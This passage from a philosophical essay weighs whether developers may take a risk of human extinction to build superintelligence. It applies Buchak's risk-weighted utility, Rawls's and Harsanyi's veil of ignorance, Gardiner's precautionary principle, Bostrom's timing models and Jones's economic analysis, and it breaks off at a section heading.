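In Buchak's example, a man has a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and could move to a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of leaving him with 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser would narrowly prefer to move. If the man is cautious, he might instead weight each improvement by the square of its probability. He is sure of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of gaining 3 more, which he weights at 0.64, a 30% chance of a further 2, weighted at 0.09, and a 1% chance of a final 1,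 weighted at 0.0001. The total is about 3.1, so he stays in his job.

Someone with the same attitude values the AI gamble at 10 × (1 − *p*)² and accepts it if *p* is below about 68%. Buchak also considers people with the opposite attitude, who weight improvements by the square root of their probability. They would accept the AI gamble at up to a 99% chance of extinction.

These thresholds are so high because the example assumes success would be ten times as good as life today. They fall quickly if life today is worth more relative to success.

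| Value of life without superintelligence (success = 10, extinction = 0) | Expected utility accepts below | Buchak's rule, squared probabilities, accepts below | Maximin accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 68% | Never |
| 5 | 50% | 29% | Never |
| 9 | 10% | 5.1% | Never |

In the last row, the cautious chooser's threshold is almost exactly 5%, the median estimate in the survey of AI researchers. In the first row, she would refuse a 5% risk only if she raised probabilities to about the 45th power instead of squaring them. Someone that cautious wouldn't risk her present life for an even chance at a life ten trillion times as good. So at the probabilities experts usually give, the value of success matters much more than the choice between Harsanyi's rule and Buchak's.

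But we can't look up that value. Harsanyi explains that economists estimate a person's utilities from the risks they are willing to take. For example, if a man pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, he values $1,000 at least 1,000 times as much as $5. By this method, saying that success is worth 10 and life today 1 means that a person would accept up to a 90% chance of death to get success. Few people with tolerable lives would accept that risk for any amount of wealth or health. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance belongs in the last row of the table, and a developer who puts her in the first row has assumed the consent he was trying to prove. Buchak can separate how much a person values success from her attitude to risk, but she too needs evidence about both.

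### Choosing for strangers

Buchak's further argument for caution concerns decisions made for other people. Suppose an acquaintance hurts his shoulder. The cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, and you have to treat it without knowing how he feels about risk. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly help a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him, unless a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely.

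She concludes that when we choose for someone whose risk attitude we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If we do know his attitude, we should use it. Her reason is that people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification than people who end up well off. For example, if we treated a man's pain with heat and left him in agony, it would be irresponsible to justify the choice by telling him that heat would have helped a spasm.

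Buchak treats attitudes to risk differently from tastes. If you are buying someone ice cream and don't know which flavour he likes, it makes sense to be swayed by learning that most people prefer chocolate. But Buchak says that learning that most people would take a risk couldn't sway her if she knew that a sizeable minority would not. This would weaken a common defence of AI development. Even if a survey found that 70% of people would accept the gamble, a developer who took it on everyone's behalf would be treating the other 30%'s refusal as a mere difference in taste.

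But if the developer holds back for the sake of the cautious 30%, some of the others may die of diseases that AI could have cured, and they too can ask for a justification. Buchak accepts this. She doesn't recommend maximin, because people can complain about missing a large benefit as well as about suffering a harm, and because she thinks someone who never drives for fear of an accident is unreasonable. Her principle gives developers a reason to be more careful with other people's lives than with their own, but she sets no exact limit on reasonable caution, and the squared probabilities are only an illustration.

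### Rawls's conditions as a precautionary principle

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner proposed that we should follow maximin and take precautions against a threat when Rawls's three conditions hold and the outcomes we are considering are realistic.

Gardiner requires a threat to be credible because anyone can imagine a disaster. According to *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay, Gardiner shares the central concern of the philosopher Neil Manson, who criticised a cruder rule that forbids any activity that might cause a catastrophe. Manson argued that this rule defeats itself because precautions can also have terrible consequences. A ban on AI might conceivably leave us without the means to stop a plague, so the rule would forbid both AI and the ban. AI catastrophe is credible enough to meet Gardiner's requirement when well-informed researchers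 give it probabilities of 5% or more.

It is also fairly clear that we lack reliable probabilities, since experts' estimates vary widely. But this uncertainty doesn't always favour refusal. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to focus on the worst case. One is that we can't assign sharp probabilities and so should assume unfavourable ones. The other, which is Buchak's view, is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when we know the probabilities. Suppose someone thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is between 1% and 50% and cautiously assumes 50%. If catastrophe is worth 0, life today 1 and success 10, the gamble still has an expected utility of 5, and she should take it. If life today is worth 9 instead, she should refuse.

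Extinction easily counts as intolerable, but the condition that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum is harder to meet. A healthy woman with a good income in Denmark may well feel that she has enough, but someone behind the veil might turn out to be a farmer whose children have malaria, for whom the gains could matter enormously. Maximin guarantees only what the worst-off person has, and for hundreds of millions of people that is far from satisfactory.

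The best reply is that the farmer doesn't need superintelligence. Bed nets, vaccines and better government would give him most of what he urgently lacks, and narrow AI might help with the rest, so gambling on superintelligence now might add fairly little, even for him. This is plausible for malaria, which rich countries eliminated without AI, but less so for ageing or most cancers. The reply also assumes that somebody will provide the nets and vaccines.

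Gardiner's principle therefore supports precaution against superintelligence more strongly when the alternatives are better. It doesn't support doing nothing for the farmer, and a government that halted AI on these grounds while cutting malaria spending would weaken its own case.

### If waiting might also end in extinction

Humanity could also die out without AI, for example through an engineered pandemic, although the discussion so far has treated not building superintelligence as safe. Extinction is then the worst outcome whether or not we build it. Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it provides no basis for choosing between the two.

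If two societies are equally good for their worst-off members, Rawls compares the second worst off, and so on. We can apply the same tie-breaker to outcomes when extinction is the worst outcome with or without superintelligence. The second-worst outcome is success, worth 10, if we build superintelligence, and life as it is now, worth 1, if we don't. The tie-breaker therefore recommends building it, even if building carries a 99% chance of extinction and waiting carries one in a million. A tiny change in the facts has turned a rule that seemed absurdly cautious into an absurdly reckless one, which is the kind of behaviour Harsanyi complained about.

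Rules that use probabilities don't have this problem. If life today is worth 1 and humanity has a 2% chance of dying out without superintelligence, the expected-utility threshold rises only from 90% to 90.2%, and the squared-probability threshold from about 68% to 69%. The background risk matters more when life today is worth 9. It then lowers the value of waiting to 8.82, and Harsanyi's chooser would accept up to an 11.8% chance of AI catastrophe instead of 10%.

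All this assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove the background risk. Bostrom's comparison with surgery for an otherwise fatal condition likewise depends on how large the risk is without the operation and whether the operation would cure the condition. Defenders of AI development who appeal to pandemics need to estimate how likely a pandemic is to kill everyone and whether superintelligence would prevent it. The mere possibility of such a pandemic isn't enough, just as a surgeon can't justify a dangerous operation by saying that the patient could die anyway.

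### When everyone shares the same fate

The veil is most useful when people's fates differ. Suppose a dam would benefit 99% of a country and drown the other 1%, who live in a valley. People who know they live on the hills may happily vote for it. Behind the veil, each of them has a 1% chance of living in the valley, so they have to treat the drownings as a risk to themselves.

The people who create a risk of human extinction also bear it. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the chief executive of the company building it has the same 5% chance of dying from it as a farmer does. If they also had the same to gain, a veil of ignorance that hid their identities and wealth would not change the gamble for either of them.

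AI developers know that they might suffer from the risks they impose. The veil's usual criticism of people who impose risks, that they wouldn't do so if they might be the ones to suffer, therefore doesn't apply to them. A sincere developer can say that he is only taking a chance he would take for himself, and imagining that he doesn't know who he is won't show him that he is wrong. Objections to his gamble must rest on something else, such as his lack of permission or his estimate of the odds.

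The veil still matters because it hides differences between people, including their ages, how long they have left to live, and how much they would gain. Suppose that success would leave nine people in ten with what they have now, worth 1, and give the tenth 91. The average is still 10, so Harsanyi's chooser still accepts any chance of extinction below 90%. But someone who squares probabilities gives very little weight to her small chance of being among the winners, so her threshold drops from about 68% to about 27%. Without the veil, the nine in ten who knew that they would gain nothing would refuse at any probability of extinction.

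A promise to spread the benefits could therefore change what cautious people would accept behind the veil. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) uses the veil to ask what principles should govern AI, and suggests that people behind it might insist that advanced AI bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. Given these numbers, a developer who wants to claim their hypothetical consent has a strong reason to accept that condition.

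The calculation for unequal gains combines uncertainty about whether the gamble succeeds with uncertainty about who one is. Buchak's own argument covers only uncertainty about who one is, because she considers only societies whose outcomes are certain. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that extending her method to uncertain prospects leads to choices that go against everyone's preferences.

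People behind a veil of ignorance can choose a risk that the only person who bears it would refuse. Suppose a safe policy gives Ann 7 and Bob 10, while a risky policy gives Ann an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of 0, and still gives Bob 10. Ann weights each possible gain above the worst outcome by the square of its probability, so the risky policy is worth only 6.4 to her and she prefers the safe one. Bob is indifferent, and he would also prefer the safe policy if it gave him slightly more than 10. Now consider someone who weights gains as Ann does but has an equal chance of being Ann or Bob. The risky policy gives her a 90% chance of 10, which she values at 8.1. She values the safe policy at 7 plus a quarter of 3, or 7.75, so she chooses the risky one.

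That result is awkward for a method meant to protect people from risks they wouldn't take. It doesn't arise if everyone has the same prospects and the same attitude to risk, because the gamble behind the veil is then identical to each person's own. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, raises a different objection to Buchak, rejecting the assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Buchak's advice about the injured shoulder doesn't depend on that assumption, and it may be the more useful part of her work for thinking about AI.

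### People who might never exist

The people who would live after us also have a stake in the gamble. If we put them behind the veil with us, each chooser has to consider that she might be born in 2300 or might never be born.

Including future people behind the veil does not by itself call for more caution. If their lives would be worth 1 without superintelligence and 10 with it, they face the same gamble as we do, and the expected-utility threshold remains a 90% risk of catastrophe. Including them increases both the number of people who could lose their lives or never have them and the number who could benefit.

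The answer changes if later people would get the benefits anyway, because they would then bear the risk of the gamble without gaining anything from it. Suppose humanity would eventually learn to build superintelligence safely if it waited. People alive today would miss out and have lives worth 1, but everyone after them would have lives worth 10. If ten people will live later for each person alive today, the average value of waiting is about 9.2, and Harsanyi's chooser accepts the gamble only if the chance of extinction is below about 8%. With a hundred later people for each person alive today, the threshold is about 0.9%.

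The case for delay also depends on whether waiting would result in safe superintelligence. Later people would have less reason to want a delay if it only gave the lead to a more careless developer, or if civilisation collapsed in the meantime.

On these assumptions, the thresholds stay the same if we average over only the people who come to exist. If the gamble fails, the only people to count are the ones it kills, and their average is 0.

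Maximin does worse here. Some possible people will never exist whatever we do, so if we count them, the worst position is the same under every policy and maximin again gives no basis for choosing. Harsanyi points out that even if we count only actual people, Rawls's principle would have each generation save nothing for later ones, since technical progress will make later generations richer. Delaying superintelligence is a little like saving, because people who are now poor or ill would go without for the sake of people who will be better off. Rawls avoided the conclusion about saving by assuming that people behind the veil care about their descendants. Harsanyi thought this assumption was ad hoc, but most parents would probably accept it, and parents who care about their grandchildren have good reason to want those grandchildren to exist.

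### What people choose in experiments

Philosophers disagree about what people would choose behind the veil, so some researchers have tried asking people. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) describe asking groups of students in the United States, Canada and Poland to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew what their own incomes would be.

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which repeats the experiment with AI agents, describes the original design. The original experiment had 34 groups of five students. Each student ranked four principles and studied how they would affect five income classes. In each of four practice rounds, the student picked a principle, drew a class at random and received a dollar for every $10,000 of that class's income. The group then discussed the principles and chose one without knowing the exact income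 distributions it would apply to.

About 78% of all the groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income. Of the 26 groups that worked under the standard conditions in Poland and North America, 23 chose such a floor, two chose to limit the gap between rich and poor, one chose the highest average with no constraint, and none chose Rawls's principle of making the worst-off class as rich as possible. The North American groups set floors averaging around $11,000, a little above the hypothetical poverty line of $10,000. The Polish groups set theirs at nearly $20,000.

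Students said they didn't want anyone to starve, but they also wanted people to have a reason to work and a chance to become rich. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who had predicted something like this and compared the income floor to fire insurance. People insure their houses because losing one with no money to replace it would be a calamity, but they don't spend everything they have on making the worst case as good as possible.

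The students' choice of a floor seems to count against the AI gamble, since extinction lies below any floor that anyone would set. It is limited evidence, though, because they could guarantee their floor by giving up only a little average income. Guaranteeing that AI doesn't kill everyone would mean forgoing superintelligence, and even that would leave the other risks. The experiment doesn't show whether the students would have given up that much for a floor, or whether they would have accepted a 1% chance of falling below it.

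*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) applied the veil of ignorance to life-and-death dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a footbridge into its path. Participants imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, so pushing would give them a five in six chance of living. They then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who hadn't done the exercise.

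The researchers also tested whether thinking about probabilities could alone explain this effect. In a study of 735 people, a self-driving car could either kill its one passenger or hit nine pedestrians. One group imagined having a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian, as they would if they were equally likely to be any of the ten people. Another group imagined having a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. The first group later supported saving the nine pedestrians more than the second did.

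During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to a 65-year-old who had arrived first or to a 25-year-old who came moments later. Either would live to 80 if saved. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, people who first imagined an even chance of being each patient became more likely to favour saving the younger one. Older participants, who had opposed this, came to support it.

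In both the trolley and the ventilator cases, somebody dies whichever choice is made, so the worst outcome is the same either way, and people sensibly compare the odds and the years of life. The AI gamble resembles these cases only as far as humanity is also in danger without AI. Someone who would push the man off the footbridge to improve her chance of surviving from one in six to five in six hasn't shown that she would risk a life that was safe.

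People chose quite differently in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023). Across five online studies, 2,508 participants each joined a group of four in a tree-harvesting game where some positions were much more productive than others. They decided whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible. Those who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose to help the disadvantaged. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high in the first study and between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. In the fifth study, which called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them, the researchers found no clear effect.

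People who had chosen behind the veil also tended to stand by a decision to help the disadvantaged. In the second study, 66% of them repeated that choice after moving to a position where it no longer benefited them, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start.

These participants don't seem to have been thinking mainly about risk. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while references to fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51.2%. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field he or she would get, "I might as well make it more fair for everyone". However, *Economics of the community mechanism* reports that Kameda and colleagues found a close match between how people divided money among three strangers and which lotteries they chose for themselves. But *An experimental investigation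 of social risk preferences for health* found no association between aversion to risk and aversion to inequality in people's prospects before the outcome is known.

If fairness mostly drives choices behind the veil, the experiments are a poor guide to whether people would accept a risk of extinction. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, people allocating harm spread it over a group 59% of the time to avoid hurting one person badly, even though this increased the total harm. In an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, spreading the harm could spare no one. To learn what chance of such a catastrophe people would accept, researchers would have to offer them a gamble that everyone wins or loses together, and ask how bad the odds could get before they refused.

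## Would the same gamble be acceptable to everyone?

Real people, unlike those behind a veil of ignorance, know how old, ill or poor they are, and this affects whether they would want to gamble on superintelligence. The most developed argument that people now alive have reason to take the gamble is in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He judges the gamble mainly by its effect on their life expectancy, and also considers who would want to take it sooner and who would rather wait.

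### Surgery on everyone at once

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. A man who puts the revolver down is safe, but everyone now alive will die of something if medicine stays as it is, and about 170,000 people die every day. Humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, she can expect to live for several months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that gradually rises. The operation might kill her, but if it works she gains many healthy years. Whether and when she should have it depends on things like her tolerance for risk and whether a better surgeon will soon be available. Ageing is the main disease in this comparison, because Bostrom expects that a superintelligence whose goals fit human values could cure diseases and make old people young again.

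He is right that refusing the gamble doesn't make anyone safe. But the heart patient decides for herself, and the surgeon operates only on her. A company that launches a superintelligence is more like a surgeon who operates on everyone in the hospital, including visitors, some of whom are healthy children. Even if the operation were good for the average person in the building, it could still be bad for many people there.

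### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Let *L*₀ be the number of years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, and *L*₁ the number if it succeeds. If launching has probability *p* of killing everyone at once, a person's life expectancy after the decision to launch is (1 − *p*) × *L*₁. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

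(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, or *p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age of people now alive (a little over 30). For *L*₁, he supposes that new medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the current rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

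This number is the risk at which life expectancy would stay the same, and Bostrom doesn't claim that anyone should accept it. He counts only people who already exist, and he writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

The formula is more useful for showing how the answer changes with the person and the prize. The thresholds below are illustrations, not estimates of what anyone would accept.

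| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it succeeds | How the person values years | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | All equally | 25% |
| 40 | 60 | All equally | 33% |
| 6 | 26 | All equally | 77% |
| 40 | 1,400 | All equally | 97% |
| 40 | 1,400 | Each year 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| 40 | 1,400 | Diminishing returns, γ = 0.26 | 93% |
| 40 | 1,400 | Diminishing returns, γ = 0.8 | 51% |

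In the first three rows, success adds the same 20 years to each life, but the person with six years left would accept three times as much risk as the person with 60 years left. In the fifth row, the person cares less about years further away. At a 3% discount, 40 years count for about 18 and 1,400 years for about 33, so the threshold falls by more than half.

In the last two rows, each extra year is worth less the more years a person already has. A life of *L* years has a utility of *L*^(1−γ), so the threshold becomes 1 − (*L*₀/*L*₁)^(1−γ). If γ is zero, all years count equally, and the higher γ is, the less later years add. Bostrom uses 0.26 as a typical value from health economics, with a range of 0.15 to 0.35. He applies it to years he has already discounted and adjusted for quality, so the 93% is not his result. The 0.8 is far outside his range and represents a much more cautious person.

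Readers can test which γ fits them by imagining a drug that will either double their remaining years or kill them today. Bostrom thinks few people would take it at even odds. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would still take it at a 39% chance of death, which seems high. Suppose a woman with 40 years left would accept at most a 1% chance of death to double them. By the same formula, she would accept at most about 5% to get 1,400 years, which is just over five doublings of 40. The median estimate of the risk in the survey of AI researchers is also 5%, so a cautious person might refuse the gamble even for 1,400 years.

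### When to operate

In Bostrom's richer models, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. A year's delay then lowers the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and a launch today would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so the delay does nearly as much harm as good. The best delay is about eight months. If the risk started at 50%, the best delay would be a little over nine years, and if it started at 5%, it would be best to launch at once. At this rate of progress, it is never worth waiting for the risk to fall much below 19%.

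Shorter waits are better when safety improves very quickly or very slowly, because researchers soon finish most of the work in the first case and there is little to wait for in the second. But if the risk starts at 99% and never falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

In Bostrom's most detailed models, safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because researchers can then test it directly. For many initial levels of risk, the best plan in these models is to reach that point fast and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or by becoming a permanent ban.

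These models support a much more careful policy than launching at any risk below 97%. Their results also depend heavily on what medicine could do without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case where we become confident that other research will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people could then expect to survive a long delay, and it might make sense to spend 50 years making AI safe. Anyone who cares about the 170,000 daily deaths therefore has a reason to fund research on ageing, whatever they think about superintelligence.

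### Longer lives or richer ones?

AI developers also promise wealth, and people may accept less risk for wealth than for a longer life. The economist Charles Jones analysed both cases in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of human extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figure for illustration.

Society has to decide how long to keep using the AI. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, while the AI adds 10%, so it is worth using at first. But as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% risk of extinction is then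 as bad as losing the 10% that the AI adds.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the returns to consumption diminish. Jones and Bostrom both use γ for diminishing returns, but Jones's applies to consumption and Bostrom's to years of life, so the two values are not directly comparable. If Jones's γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a 33% total risk of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and they should never start.

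In Jones's second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. He calculates the highest risk worth taking for each of several possible benefits.

| γ | 10% growth, same lifespans | Infinite consumption at once, same lifespans | 10% growth, lifespans doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a far larger one. As Jones explains, longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both change how long people live. If the real risk is around 5%, a developer who offers only wealth would be close to the maximum risk acceptable to people with a γ of 2 and well above the maximum for people with a γ of 3. The case for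 accepting large risks therefore depends mostly on whether superintelligence would deliver medical advances that extend life.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that, in some scenarios, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least a tenth of all consumption every year to avoid even small risks of extinction.

### The Faust parameter

Some people would take the gamble for knowledge rather than for money or extra years of life. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He gives the true quantum theory of gravity and the nature of consciousness as examples, and confesses that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

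Many readers took this figure for his estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explains that it was not, then gives a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He thinks the race is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. It is only a coincidence that his 2% estimate matches the risk he would accept. A person might put the danger at 30% and accept no more than 1%, or the other way round.

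The Faust parameter is a good idea because it requires people to state how much risk they would accept and for what. Their answers depend on how much they value the prize. A physicist may long to understand quantum gravity, while a farmer with a sick child may not care about it. Aaronson would risk the farmer's child for knowledge the farmer never asked for, and we can't infer from his 2% what risk the farmer would accept.

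Häggström warns that risks accumulate over successive releases, so a Faust parameter makes more sense as a limit on the whole project's total risk than as a limit for each model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% at the 35th. Someone who would accept only 2% in total could accept 35 releases only if each carried a risk of less than about 0.06%. Häggström doesn't reveal his own parameter, but he puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, far above anything he would accept.

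### Old and young, poor and rich

Bostrom acknowledges that people have conflicting interests in when superintelligence is launched. Other things being equal, he thinks people who are old or sick, or whose lives are poor or miserable, should want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. Old and sick people have less to lose if the gamble fails and are less able to wait for better odds. People whose lives are poor or miserable also give up less if they die, and they gain more if superintelligence brings abundance.

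The conflict appears when we put individuals into his delay model in place of the average person. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a young woman with 60 years left would do best to wait about four years, while a man with six years left would do best to launch today. If everyone waited the four years, about half the people in his position would die before the launch, but launching today would expose her to a risk that waiting could have reduced by a third.

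Jones's first model gives a similar result for income. With a γ of 2 and a 1% yearly risk, an American who consumes half the national average would want to use the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of about 11%. One who consumes twice the average wouldn't want to start. But the model also implies that anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, would be better off dead. That group includes a large part of humanity, most of whom would find the claim insulting. Jones's general point may still be right, but we shouldn't use his formula to guess how a poor farmer would choose.

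People's stated wishes may also differ from what Bostrom concludes is in their interest. He notes that groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is, that people may care about their grandchildren or future generations, and that some may want superintelligence early for profit or glory. For example, an old billionaire who owns shares in an AI company has reasons to hurry other than his age.

### Should the worst off come first?

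Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the sick, the old and the poor have the most to gain and the least time to wait. He finds that poor people have fewer years left to lose on average than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations, because their lower life expectancy outweighs the difference in age.

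His conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. The old get priority if the badly off are people with few years left. If they are people whose whole lives will be short, he thinks the old are still somewhat worse off than the young in rich countries, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. On what he calls the "full cup" view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. Children would then get priority, because they might never reach 70, and the best launch date would be much later.

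Bostrom rejects the full-cup view. He suspects it seems right only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, and it would be wrong to treat their deaths as unimportant.

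His argument has another problem, which doesn't depend on the full-cup view. Bostrom decides who is worst off by looking at how people would fare without superintelligence. But if the gamble fails, the worst-off people will be the children it kills, because they will have had the shortest lives. Suppose a five-year-old would otherwise live to 80 and an 80-year-old would live to 86, and success would add 20 years to both lives. If we add up their years, the gamble is worth taking if the risk of failure is below 33%. If we give extra weight to short lives, for example by adding the square roots of their total lifespans, the threshold falls to 23%. So giving priority to the worst off can favour caution if we count the people whom the gamble itself would make worst off.

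The old man can fairly reply that he will certainly die if everyone waits, whereas the child will probably survive the gamble. This is a serious complaint, but it doesn't follow that the child must bear the risk. A society that delayed superintelligence for her sake could also spend heavily on treating his diseases, which would weaken his complaint.

### Grandchildren and descendants

An old woman may care more about her granddaughter's life than about her own. Bostrom thinks such feelings roughly cancel out, because young people also have a reason to hurry for the sake of the parents and grandparents they love. Within his model this is about right. Suppose the grandmother has six years left, the girl has 70, and success would give each of them 20 more. If each thought only of herself, the grandmother would accept a risk of up to 77% and the girl up to 22%. If each cared about the other as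 much as herself, they would both accept up to about 34%.

But it doesn't cancel out for people who haven't been born, since they can't care about anyone yet and the model doesn't count them. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction. The grandmother who dies in bed leaves a family behind, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill her family too and end everything she hoped to pass on.

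Ignoring this difference has odd results. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom could stand more generally for the share of the population expected to die. If so, a plan to kill 97% of people for certain and give the rest 1,400 years each would also pass his simplest test, because average remaining life would be 42 years instead of 40. Nobody would accept that plan, yet it would guarantee about 240 million survivors who could have children, which a 97% chance of extinction would not. Jones also treats the two kinds of risk alike, but he acknowledges that many people feel they are different and that accounting for this could lower his cutoffs.

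Counting future people can completely change the answer. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely, because so many people might live later. He leaves that perspective for another paper. Jones finds that giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution. It lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% if AI also halves death rates for good, because all later generations would live longer too. The 90% figure assumes that nobody would ever halve death rates without this gamble, which is hard to believe over many centuries.

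Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and for reducing people's interests to the length and quality of their lives. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would be astonished by the question rather than answer 95% or even 1%. This is a guess, but a plausible one. People want to see their children grow up, to finish what they are doing, and to live in a world they understand, and many don't want to live for a thousand years.

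Häggström is a counterexample to the simple model. He was 58 when he wrote his reply and probably has fewer than 40 years left, so if he cared only about his life expectancy, he should accept a risk even higher than 97%. Yet he finds the rush to superintelligence abhorrent. A defender of Bostrom could say that people like Häggström misunderstand their own interests, but that invites the charge of paternalism. Bostrom doesn't say this, and his model is still useful to people who care mainly about living longer, but it covers only one of the things people value.

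### One decision for many people

Nobody can launch a superintelligence for the old and withhold it from the young, so any decision has to combine their answers. Suppose the world has three equally large groups, whose members have 60, 40 and 6 years left to live, and success would add 20 years to every life. The groups' thresholds, from the table above, are 25%, 33% and 77%.

If we average the three groups' thresholds, the gamble is acceptable below a risk of 45%. If we instead add up everyone's expected years of life, it is worth taking below 36%. In a vote, the middle group decides, so a majority would accept any risk below 33%. If we follow the group with the lowest threshold, the limit is 25%. A 30% risk is therefore acceptable under every rule except the last, but a 40% risk is acceptable only under the first.

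Averaging thresholds is the hardest of these to defend. A threshold isn't an amount of welfare, and people can distort the average by exaggerating. If the old group claimed it would accept any risk short of certain death, the average would rise to about 53%, although nobody's real interests had changed. Adding up years avoids this, but it assumes that a year is worth the same to everyone, and it allows large losses for some if others gain enough.

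Exaggerating wouldn't help anyone in a majority vote. Häggström thinks that the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is the least that developers should obtain, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A vote would be much better than a calculation by the developer, because people could base their votes on whatever they cared about, including their descendants. But children can't vote, and they have the most years to lose, so an electorate of adults would probably accept more risk than the whole population. A vote also gives the same weight to someone who slightly prefers the gamble as to someone who dreads it.

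Following the most cautious reasonable person resembles Buchak's rule for choosing on behalf of strangers, but her rule is about attitudes to risk. The people with 60 years left have more to lose, but they needn't be more cautious than anyone else. To apply her rule, we should compare people with the same stakes. Among people who have 40 years left and could gain 1,400, the thresholds were 93% for someone with Bostrom's typical attitude, 51% for a much more cautious person, and 5% for the woman who would risk only 1% to double her remaining years. She doesn't seem unreasonable, and if she isn't, a developer who followed Buchak's rule could take at most a 5% risk, even if everyone cared only about lifespan.

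Some people, like Jonas, would accept no risk of extinction for the sake of longer lives. If their view is also reasonable, the most cautious person can veto the gamble, and someone else might die as a result. Much then depends on who decides which views are reasonable, and an AI developer is badly placed to decide that.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

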